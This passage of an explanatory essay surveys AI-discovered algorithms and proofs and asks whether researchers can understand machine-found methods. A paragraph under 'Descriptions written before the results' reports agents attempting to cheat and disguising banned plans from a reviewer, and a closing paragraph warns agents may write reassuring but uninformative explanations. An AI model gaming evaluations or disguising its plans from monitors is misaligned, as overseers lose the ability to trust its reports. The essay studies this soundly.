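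In a 2025 Nature paper, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a neural network as the update rule. The player in their system, DiscoRL, outputs the probabilities of its possible actions, a conventional value estimate, and lists of numbers that have no assigned meaning. The system develops the rule as follows:

1. The rule network reads a stretch of play, including the rewards and the player's later outputs.
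2. It produces targets for the action probabilities and the unassigned numbers.
3. The player changes its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
4. After several such updates, the system calculates how a small change to the rule network would have improved the player's score, and makes that change.

The numbers therefore come to have a meaning only if that meaning helps the player learn. Many players train at once, and DiscoRL replaced each one after 20 million to 200 million steps, according to *GREMLIN* (2026), which repeats the procedure on a smaller scale. Finding the best rule from 57 Atari games took about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in total.

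That rule, Disco57, averaged 13.86 on Atari games, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, according to davidlxu's (2026) notes on the Nature paper *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. The average leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Disco57 beat the earlier rules that people had designed, but the system had developed it on these same games, so its results elsewhere are better evidence. It also worked on three benchmarks that were not used to develop it, and a second rule, Disco103, did even better after training on a wider range of environments.

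The rule's internal quantities partly match known ones. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of this work, found that a learned rule had its own alternative to the value function. The rule also used *bootstrapping*, which means correcting a prediction by using a later one. This was a rediscovery, since people had used bootstrapping for decades.

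Google DeepMind's *disco rl* explains that the DiscoRL predictions contain information about upcoming large rewards and about how undecided the player will be between actions. The company calls their meaning novel, though existing methods use similar information. A value function also responds to upcoming rewards, and soft actor-critic, a well-known method from 2018, counts future indecision as part of a situation's value. But nobody told the DiscoRL rule to predict these things, so the rule is one of the better candidates for a new component in machine learning.

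However, DiscoRL is an automatic search, not a research agent. It adjusts the weights of one network inside a framework that people designed, including the framework's empty slots for new predictions. DiscoRL shows that an automatic search can find a learning rule people had not found, but it is weak evidence about whether a language model could propose one.

### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is closer to a research agent. Its language models repeatedly rewrite a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the models then modify the best ones. One of its results was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications.

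The ordinary method of multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Using his method twice, first on the 4×4 matrices as 2×2 grids of blocks and then to multiply the blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49. Google DeepMind described its result as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years.

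A computer can easily confirm that the scheme is correct by expanding the 48 products. Confirming that it was new took more care, because older schemes used as few multiplications or fewer. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published a method based on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

With x = (2, 3) and y = (5, 4), both sides equal 22. The right side has three multiplications and the left has two. But x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so a program can calculate these products once and reuse them. For 4×4 matrices, the 16 entries of the answer then need two multiplications each, and the rows and columns need another 16, for a total of 48. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970.

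These methods work only if the entries *commute*, meaning that the order in which they are multiplied does not matter. Expanding the right side of Winograd's identity gives y₂x₂ where the left side has x₂y₂, and also leaves y₂y₁ − y₁y₂. The two sides are still equal for ordinary or complex numbers, but usually not for matrices, because AB and BA are usually different.

This matters because fast multiplication of large matrices is recursive. A program splits each matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks, applies the scheme as if each block were a number, and then multiplies the blocks in the same way. Winograd's and Waksman's methods would give wrong answers here because they need the entries to commute, and the blocks are matrices, which generally don't. AlphaEvolve's scheme doesn't have this requirement. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, it takes 48⁵, or about 255 million, multiplications,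 10% fewer than Strassen's 49⁵.

The claim of novelty therefore holds, but only under specific conditions. An earlier Google DeepMind system had reached 47 multiplications in 2022, though only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1. Anyone who ignored these conditions would have thought the 48-multiplication scheme was already obsolete when it appeared.

Specialists had missed the scheme for half a century, but the technique used to find it was more familiar. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searched for schemes by gradient-based optimization, a standard tool of machine learning.

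For extremely large matrices, theorists already knew methods that needed fewer operations than AlphaEvolve's scheme. Applied repeatedly, the scheme takes about n^2.79 multiplications for n×n matrices, while the best theoretical methods of the time took roughly n^2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it proved that no method can do better. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that colleagues had often been extremely confident that the lowest possible exponent was 2. Aaronson was even more surprised that an AI could prove it was higher, having expected this to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

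### Solutions already in print

GPT-5 found papers that already contained solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrongly announced that the model had been the first to solve them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the announcement.

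The solutions were correct, so checking the proofs would not have exposed the mistake. OpenAI staff had misread the website's label, which recorded what one mathematician knew, as a record of what mathematicians collectively knew. Finding the papers was still useful, and no one else had connected them to the list.

This mistake is much less likely with a famous problem. In 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro solved the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Aaronson calls it one of the central open problems in discrete geometry in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. So many people had worked on it that someone would almost certainly have noticed an existing solution.

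### Multiplying below n log n

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it was given. The solutions included faster algorithms for the Fourier transform and for multiplying whole numbers.

The method taught at school takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a much faster method and conjectured that n log n steps were possible. Harvey and van der Hoeven's 2021 paper, *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, gave an algorithm that achieved this.

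Most specialists thought that nobody could do better. One reason was a theorem by Peyman Afshani and colleagues, described in cp4space's *Complexity of integer multiplication almost solved*. It showed that if a certain conjecture about sending data through networks is true, multiplication circuits need at least on the order of n log n operations. OpenAI's algorithm beats that bound, so the conjecture must be false. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) writes that the new algorithm's bound is "of course utterly ridiculous", then explains why it is plausible.

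Fast multiplication treats a number as a polynomial. The digits of 12 and 34 give x + 2 and 3x + 4, which equal the original numbers when x is 10. To multiply the polynomials, one can calculate both at three points, multiply the values, and work out which polynomial fits the results:

| x | x + 2 | 3x + 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 21 |

The polynomial that fits is 3x² + 10x + 8, and setting x to 10 gives 408. A Fourier transform does the same for numbers with many digits, using points chosen so that the calculations share most of their steps. Multiplication therefore takes less computation when the transform does.

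vitalik.eth (2026), in *What AI math is like*, explains how the new transform works. The algorithm uses a number of values that is a product of different primes, and it arranges them in a grid with one axis per prime. For 15 values, the grid is 3 by 5, and value number 7 goes to position (1, 2) because those are its remainders after division by 3 and 5. A short transform along every row and then every column gives the full 15-value transform.

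Each short transform consists mostly of *butterflies*, small steps that combine two values. The usual procedure finishes one axis before starting the next. The new algorithm works on all the axes at once and arranges the butterflies so that many happen at the same time. These form a *Walsh transform*, a simpler relative of the Fourier transform.

A common form of the Walsh transform places 2ᵏ values at the corners of a k-dimensional cube. Then, one axis at a time, it replaces each pair of neighbours along that axis with their sum and difference. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (3, −1, 7, −1) after the first axis and (10, −2, −4, 0) after the second. This takes k operations per value. The last part of the new algorithm does a very large batch of Walsh transforms with slightly less work.

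The algorithm labels each block of values with the axes already processed. It can add and subtract blocks that have the same label, and a few of these operations can swap two blocks. If one block starts with its first axis already marked as processed, a swap could save each block one step, leaving 2k − 2 steps for the pair instead of 2k. But the labels have to match before the swap, and making them match for a single pair uses up the two steps saved. The algorithm saves steps overall only when it works on large batches.

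Many of the parts are old. Mathematicians described the grid arrangement around 1960, and Rader's and Bluestein's algorithms, which handle the short transforms, date from the late 1960s. In 2022 Josh Alman and Kevin Rao had already reduced the work in a Walsh transform by a constant factor of 1/24. The unfamiliar part seems to be lining up the butterflies and sharing work across the batch. Harvey says that the multiplication algorithm builds directly on the one from 2021, but he also credits the model with "brilliant ideas". The algorithm is therefore an adaptation with at least one important new part, while it is unclear whether the weak-to-strong methods have any.

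The first version reduced the number of steps from n log n to n(log n)^(1−ε), with ε = 2⁻¹⁸². It has no practical use, because even with no other overhead it would halve the work only when log₂ n reached 2^(2¹⁸²). For a theorist, the improvement is still huge. Harvey points out that the gains between 1971 and 2021 were less than a factor of log log n, and any fixed power of log n eventually grows far larger than that.

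The tiny ε was also due more to the first proof than to the problem itself. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform of N values can be computed in about N√(log N) operations, but no fewer. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that this result applies to linear circuits, which compute the output by repeatedly taking weighted sums of two values.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits the whole October collection of 372 papers with "clever new ideas" and expects mathematicians to apply these ideas elsewhere once they understand them. Few people had yet studied most of the papers closely, so the cases in which specialists have identified the new step are stronger evidence.

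### A code that specialists lacked

One such case is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns large systems of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, where only the remainder after division by some prime p counts. According to the conjecture, even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% of them is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for finding them would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

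Proofs of this kind use *codes*, which write a possible solution with enough redundancy that a test can detect errors by reading only a few symbols. Earlier attempts used two established codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, and failed. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, studied OpenAI's proof with Khot and other specialists. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces a talk abstract in which Moshkovitz identifies the innovation as a new code and describes it as "Hadamard with a noise test".

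The description shows that the code derives from known work, as do Muon and Recursive's hashed embeddings. But specialists had spent years looking for a way around the limits of existing codes, and they recognise this one as new. That is much better evidence of an esoteric technique than a high score or a judge's rating. Moshkovitz also mentions smaller tools in the proof that may be useful elsewhere, including a probability bound that uses a trick with harmonic numbers.

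### Two proofs that people expected

The next proof confirmed a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed in 2009 about polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values always lie between 0 and 1. They conjectured that if such a polynomial has a low degree and its value varies substantially, then at least one variable must have a substantial influence on it. Without the condition on variation, the average of n variables would be a counterexample when n is large. Its degree is 1 and no variable has much influence on it, but the average of many random bits hardly varies.

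The conjecture implies a limit on what quantum computers can do. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, work out the polynomial that remains, and repeat. Once no influential bit is left, the answer hardly depends on the rest of the input. So for yes-or-no questions, a quantum computer cannot manage with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer on most inputs.

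In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof that some variable has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶, where d is the degree. David Turturean and Jim Halverson led the work, using the company's research software with an internal Claude model. Aaronson does not know how much the software and the model each contributed.

Some specialists had organised their whole research programmes around this conjecture, so the proof was clearly hard to find. But Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved it given some more years. Even an excellent result on an old problem may therefore show only that the AI solved it before people did.

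The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, had gone unproved for much longer. It is the claim that the important zeros of a function closely connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. AI had already proved that none of them is more than 3/8 away from that line (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof found with Claude. Most mathematicians had believed the hypothesis, so they were surprised only by how soon the proof came.

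Alpöge contributed substantially to the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report, according to which the proof took months of repeated work with expert guidance, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which Claude moved far ahead only near the end. A specialist may therefore have supplied some of the decisive ideas.

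The proof also relies heavily on existing mathematics. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio sees most of the field's work from the last 50 years in it. The mathematician Terence Tao, after a first look, says it draws on much of the Langlands program, a large network of links between number theory and other fields. Specialists still have to extract the new ideas from 17 million lines of computer-checked code. Until they do, nobody can tell whether the proof depends on a new kind of step or on a combination of known theorems too long for people to have found.

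### Why machine learning may be different

OpenAI's model could fail on more than 3,600 problems and still produce a historic set of results, because readers could ignore the failures. That requires a reliable way to identify the successes. The computer language Lean checks every step of a proof, and 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate. OpenAI still had to withdraw three proofs and repair 14 others, so even in mathematics some errors go undetected where the checking is incomplete.

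Suppose that agents test 4,000 machine-learning ideas, of which 40 help. If a test detects 80% of the ideas that help and passes 5% of the useless ones by chance, 32 good ideas and 198 bad ones will pass. About 86% of the apparent discoveries would be false. A second independent test of these 230 ideas would leave about 26 good ones and 10 bad ones, and a third would remove nearly all the remaining bad ones. Repeating tests can therefore eliminate most false discoveries, and the better agents on the speedrun already do this.

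Other differences between proofs and machine learning experiments may matter more. An agent using Lean can see which step of a proof fails, while a disappointing loss could come from a bad idea, a bug or a poor learning rate. A training method that works on a small model may also fail on a large one, whereas a correct proof remains correct wherever its assumptions hold. An agent can build on a proved lemma without rechecking it, but uncertainty accumulates across experimental results. If ten conclusions are each 90% likely to be right and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%.

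DiscoRL shows that discovery is possible despite noise, but it could average over billions of steps in simulated games, which give a score quickly and with little compute. AlphaEvolve has also worked on learning algorithms for games with hidden information, where researchers can calculate exactly how easy a strategy is to beat, at least in small games. It found one called VAD-CFR, according to a summary of *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*. Algorithms of this kind learn from regret, the reward a program missed by not choosing another action. VAD-CFR changes the weight of past regrets according to how unstable play has been. Researchers had already given older regrets less weight, so this change looks like an adaptation of a known method.

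In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including parts of AI development. Much of machine learning is testable, since a training run either reaches its target loss or does not. A proof checker, like a target loss, does not reward originality, so the mathematical results suggest that a scoring rule alone does not prevent invention. However, known approaches have usually already failed on a famous open problem, while tuning can often still improve a training script.

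Differences between the models may also explain part of the gap in results. OpenAI had not released the model behind its October results when it published them, and Physical Superintelligence used an internal version of Claude. Most of the machine-learning studies used publicly available models, and several ended months earlier. Running the newer models on the speedrun, with the same budget and no access to other people's entries, would help show how much of the gap comes from the kind of problem rather than the model.

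## Whether researchers can understand the methods

Whether researchers can understand the methods that research agents find is a separate question from whether those methods are new, and it depends on what counts as understanding. In 2005 the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed that scientists understand something if they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. Krenn and Champion favour this definition in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026), partly because it could apply to machines as well as people. Under this definition, understanding a training method would mean being able to say roughly where it will work and where it will fail before training anything.

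The methods from Anthropic's April study come fairly close to this standard. Wen and colleagues point out that the methods use familiar signals, such as a model's consistency or how its loss changes during training, and standard ideas from probability and information theory. The researchers could also explain why one method failed on code, but predicting the failure would have been better evidence of understanding, because explanations are easier to find once the result is known.

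A researcher can also follow every step of a method without knowing why it works. Anyone who knows basic statistics could calculate the four scores in Overlap Density, but it is unclear whether the method finds especially useful examples or mainly discards wrong labels. Researchers therefore don't know whether it would help on a dataset with hardly any wrong labels.

### How complicated the methods became

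Wen and colleagues worried that agents would pile up tricks, perhaps twenty at a time. Such a method is hard to reproduce and may be fitted to the quirks of one dataset. The team tracked complexity using Claude's rating of the code, the number of lines of code and the number of lines of pseudocode. Complexity rose with the scores early in the run, then stayed nearly level while the scores kept rising, so the later gains did not come from longer methods.

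The length of a method's pseudocode is a crude guide to how hard the method is to understand. Excluding comments, the published pseudocode has four lines for the MDL curriculum and 16 for each of the EM posterior and CCS methods, but the last two require different background knowledge.

The agents tend to delete parts of a method that did not help, which makes the method much easier to study. A method with n parts, each of which can be present or absent, has 2ⁿ versions. Cutting six parts to three therefore reduces the versions from 64 to eight, few enough for researchers to test them all and see which parts depend on each other.

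In the August study, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' written descriptions and rate each method's complexity from 1 to 100:

| Rating | Typical method |
|---|---|
| 1–15 | One standard training step with default settings |
| 16–35 | The basic recipe plus one extra piece |
| 36–60 | Two or three pieces stacked together |
| 61–80 | Four or five pieces, or a real multi-step process |
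| 81–100 | Six or more pieces interacting over several stages |

The methods became more complex during the run for all ten alignment failures. More complex methods also tended to score higher, but this doesn't show that the added complexity helped, because later methods were both more complex and better. When the researchers compared methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed.

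An invented example with four methods shows how this can happen. Two early methods have complexities of 20 and 40 and close 12% and 10% of the gap, while two late ones have complexities of 50 and 70 and close 30% and 28%. The correlation between complexity and score across all four is 0.77, yet the simpler method scores higher in both the early and late pairs. The late methods score higher because something else improved over time, such as the settings or the training data. The agents could extend each other's code, so later methods may have accumulated extra pieces.

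The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because one mostly measured the length of programs, the other rated descriptions, and the agents worked on different problems. Neither measured how hard a method is for a person to understand. Under the August ratings, a method that combines six textbook techniques scores above 80 even if a specialist could follow it easily, while a standard method with one addition scores no more than 35 even if the addition is baffling.

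### Descriptions written before the results

Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods, far too many for people to inspect by rerunning them. The agents described each method in a *mini-paper*, which was meant to let a person understand the method without rerunning it. Each mini-paper gave the motivation, related work, training objective, data and settings, but no results. The system froze the text before the agent saw a score and later posted it unchanged alongside the result, so the agent could not invent a reason that fit the outcome. A monitoring model compared the mini-paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the text omitted something a reader would need to repeat the run.

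These rules make the description a fairly reliable account of what the program does. They are less helpful for establishing why the method works, because the mini-paper records only what the agent expected. The monitor checks the text against the code but not against the literature, which may be why the description of the best deception method gives the wrong title and authors for a paper it cites.

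A complete description can still be hard to read. The deception mini-paper's title calls the method "a truth-value-gated consistency adapter". An example later in the paper is much clearer. The model says Canberra is the capital of Australia when asked directly, but accepts the answer in a document that names Sydney. Reading all 1,601 mini-papers at ten minutes each would take 267 hours, or almost seven working weeks.

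Agents may also write to persuade. In eight of the 39 confirmed cheating attempts, the agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. One reasoned that if it varied the wording enough, it could defend training data that resembled a benchmark as following a generic pattern. None of these eight methods reached the top three on a leaderboard, but the attempts are a reason to judge an agent's explanation by more than how convincing it sounds.

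### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

For decades, chess players have used programs they cannot fully explain. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) says that people trust an engine's move because the engine wins, not because they understand the move. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether some of its chess knowledge could be taught to people.

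The researchers looked for ideas that AlphaZero had learned late by picking positions in which two versions of the program preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, enough for the stronger one to score about 61% against the weaker. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so the researchers had a preferred line of play and several worse ones for each position.

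AlphaZero's neural network represents every position as a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues searched for a list of weights, v, that had as many zeros as possible and gave the preferred line a higher total v · z than the worse lines at every step. For example, if a position in the preferred line were (3, 1, 2) and its counterpart in a worse line were (1, 4, 2), the weights (1, 0, 0) would work because they give totals of 3 and 1. If a plan worked by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the preferred line had to have the lower total instead. They call each such v a *concept*.

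Most of these concepts were useless or applied to a single position, so the researchers tested whether another program could learn them. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, then discarded the 97.6% of concepts that it failed to learn.

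The researchers used a second filter to find concepts absent from human play. They fed grandmaster games and AlphaZero's games through the network and extracted the main directions in which each set of representations varied. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reproduced it more accurately than the human ones, regardless of how many directions were used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original concepts. The filter was probably biased towards classifying concepts as new, because they came from AlphaZero's games. It could also misclassify an idea as new if grandmasters knew it but rarely played it.

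Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without names for the concepts or explanations in words. Finally, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
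|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for this mix of gains and losses. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than seven.

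The improvement is therefore probably real, but it may not come entirely from the concepts. As the researchers acknowledge, seeing AlphaZero's answers may have taught the players to look for odd moves in general. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped separate the two effects. The researchers used such a control when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned a concept faster from positions that illustrated it than from random ones.

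One puzzle illustrates what the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up a queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both well-known ideas, but the grandmaster had not thought of combining them here. The grandmaster's score on puzzles testing this concept rose from none of four to two of four.

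Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what the puzzles for this concept had in common, but the player could still apply the concept to new positions. This is close to de Regt and Dieks's idea of recognising consequences without a full calculation. So experts can learn to use an unfamiliar idea before anyone can put it into words. The experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers taught only the small share that passed both filters.

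### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, checking a result can be separated more cleanly from understanding it. The proof assistant Lean can verify a proof that no person has read, although people still need to check that the final statement written in Lean means what mathematicians intended.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Levent Alpöge released it with a four-page note and no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main library declared "full confidence" in it (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then called that figure a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages, and he expected most of it to be unnecessary.

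That expectation was right, at least for the code. A version with 76,000 lines appeared five days after the first, and Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that computer checks confirmed this version too. At one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day, the original would take more than 6,000 days to read and the short version 26. Almost all of the original length therefore came from how Alpöge and Claude had produced the proof, not from the mathematics. But a shorter file is not always clearer, because one line of Lean can start an automatic search that fills in many steps.

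Proofs can also seem impossible to understand at first and become clear within weeks. The day after OpenAI released its October results, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of them. Dana Moshkovitz's first impression of the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was that it "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics", but by November she could identify the new code at its centre.

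Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that experts have also worked through and understood the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. The AI system had revised its proof twice, and Lean accepted every version. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), four researchers who had proved a special case were preparing a shorter account. They already knew where the difficulties lay, which must have helped them spot the new steps.

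A proof that people can read is not necessarily correct. In 2019 Aaronson wrote about an attempt to prove this conjecture, and the proof later turned out to be wrong.

The proof checker Lean can verify a mathematical proof that nobody understands. Machine learning has no equivalent, so researchers can trust a training method they don't understand only as far as its test results justify. When the EM posterior method made almost no difference on Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers had a likely cause to investigate because they understood the method. Otherwise, they could have done little except run more trials.

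### Whether people can keep up

In King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (2026), the AI researcher Hector Zenil says that future AI systems may explore ideas so remote from human intuition that scientists "may never fully reach or catch up". People might then have to choose between limiting science to what they can understand and letting machines produce results they cannot follow. Zenil and colleagues still consider collaboration between people and AI the most realistic and desirable outcome, with people setting the goals and judging which results matter.

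This argument combines a claim about speed with a claim about ability. The claim about speed is already plausible, since agents can write mini-papers faster than a research team can read them, and OpenAI published 372 mathematical results in one day. But researchers who fall behind on reading may still be able to understand the work, and they can choose to study only the results they plan to use.

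The claim that researchers cannot understand the methods is harder to support. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes between ideas that people are unlikely to think of but can understand once they see them, and concepts that people cannot represent at all. None of the agents' machine-learning methods published in detail seems to need a concept that people cannot represent. AlphaZero's teachable concepts do not seem to be of that kind either, although the filters used to select them would probably have removed any that were.

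The best evidence for Zenil's worry comes from gravitational-wave detectors designed by an optimization program. Krenn, who worked on them, says that the team could calculate that the designs should work, but half a year of analysis did not reveal the overall idea behind them. Quanta Magazine, however, reports that months of study did explain one design. Half a year is also a short time in physics, so this is evidence that understanding can lag behind discovery, but only weak evidence that researchers will never understand such designs.

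A better way of presenting the results can shorten the delay. Krenn's team used to need weeks to understand a computer-designed experiment in quantum optics. The team then built a program called Theseus, which draws each experiment as a graph (points joined by lines). Theseus removes every line that is not needed, roughly as researchers use ablations to find the unneeded parts of a training method. People could usually understand these designs immediately. In one case, they recognised the principle behind a way of entangling simple quantum systems and extended it to more complicated ones.

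Krenn and Champion would go further and build a "Teacher AI" that explains discoveries, answers questions and sets exercises. Schut and colleagues similarly suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why their ideas fail. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) describes the general task as expressing machine discoveries in terms that human scientists recognise.

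*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that unexplained models are harder to supervise and test, and that people need explanations to direct further research. It responds to the possibility that insisting on human understanding, which takes effort, would only slow progress. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues on principle that a collection of correct findings that nobody can explain does not fulfil the purpose of science, and that people cannot contest or correct what they do not understand. These are reasons to try to understand the methods, but they do not show that people will succeed.

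In the August results, more complex methods did not reliably beat simpler ones from the same stage, so training agents to be legible, as Wen and colleagues suggest, might not reduce performance much. Deciding what to reward is harder. If a model only rates how clear an explanation sounds, agents may learn to write explanations that reassure readers without helping them understand the method.

De Regt and Dieks's definition suggests a better measure. A reader could study an explanation and then predict what happens when someone removes part of the method or applies it to new data, and the agent would earn a reward if the predictions were right. Krenn and Champion have turned the definition into a test based on teaching, but they warn that the test does not scale. In the chess study, Schut and colleagues tried their concepts on a weaker program before asking a world champion to study them.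 A weaker language model could likewise screen explanations first to save people's time, although an explanation that helps a model might still be useless to a person.
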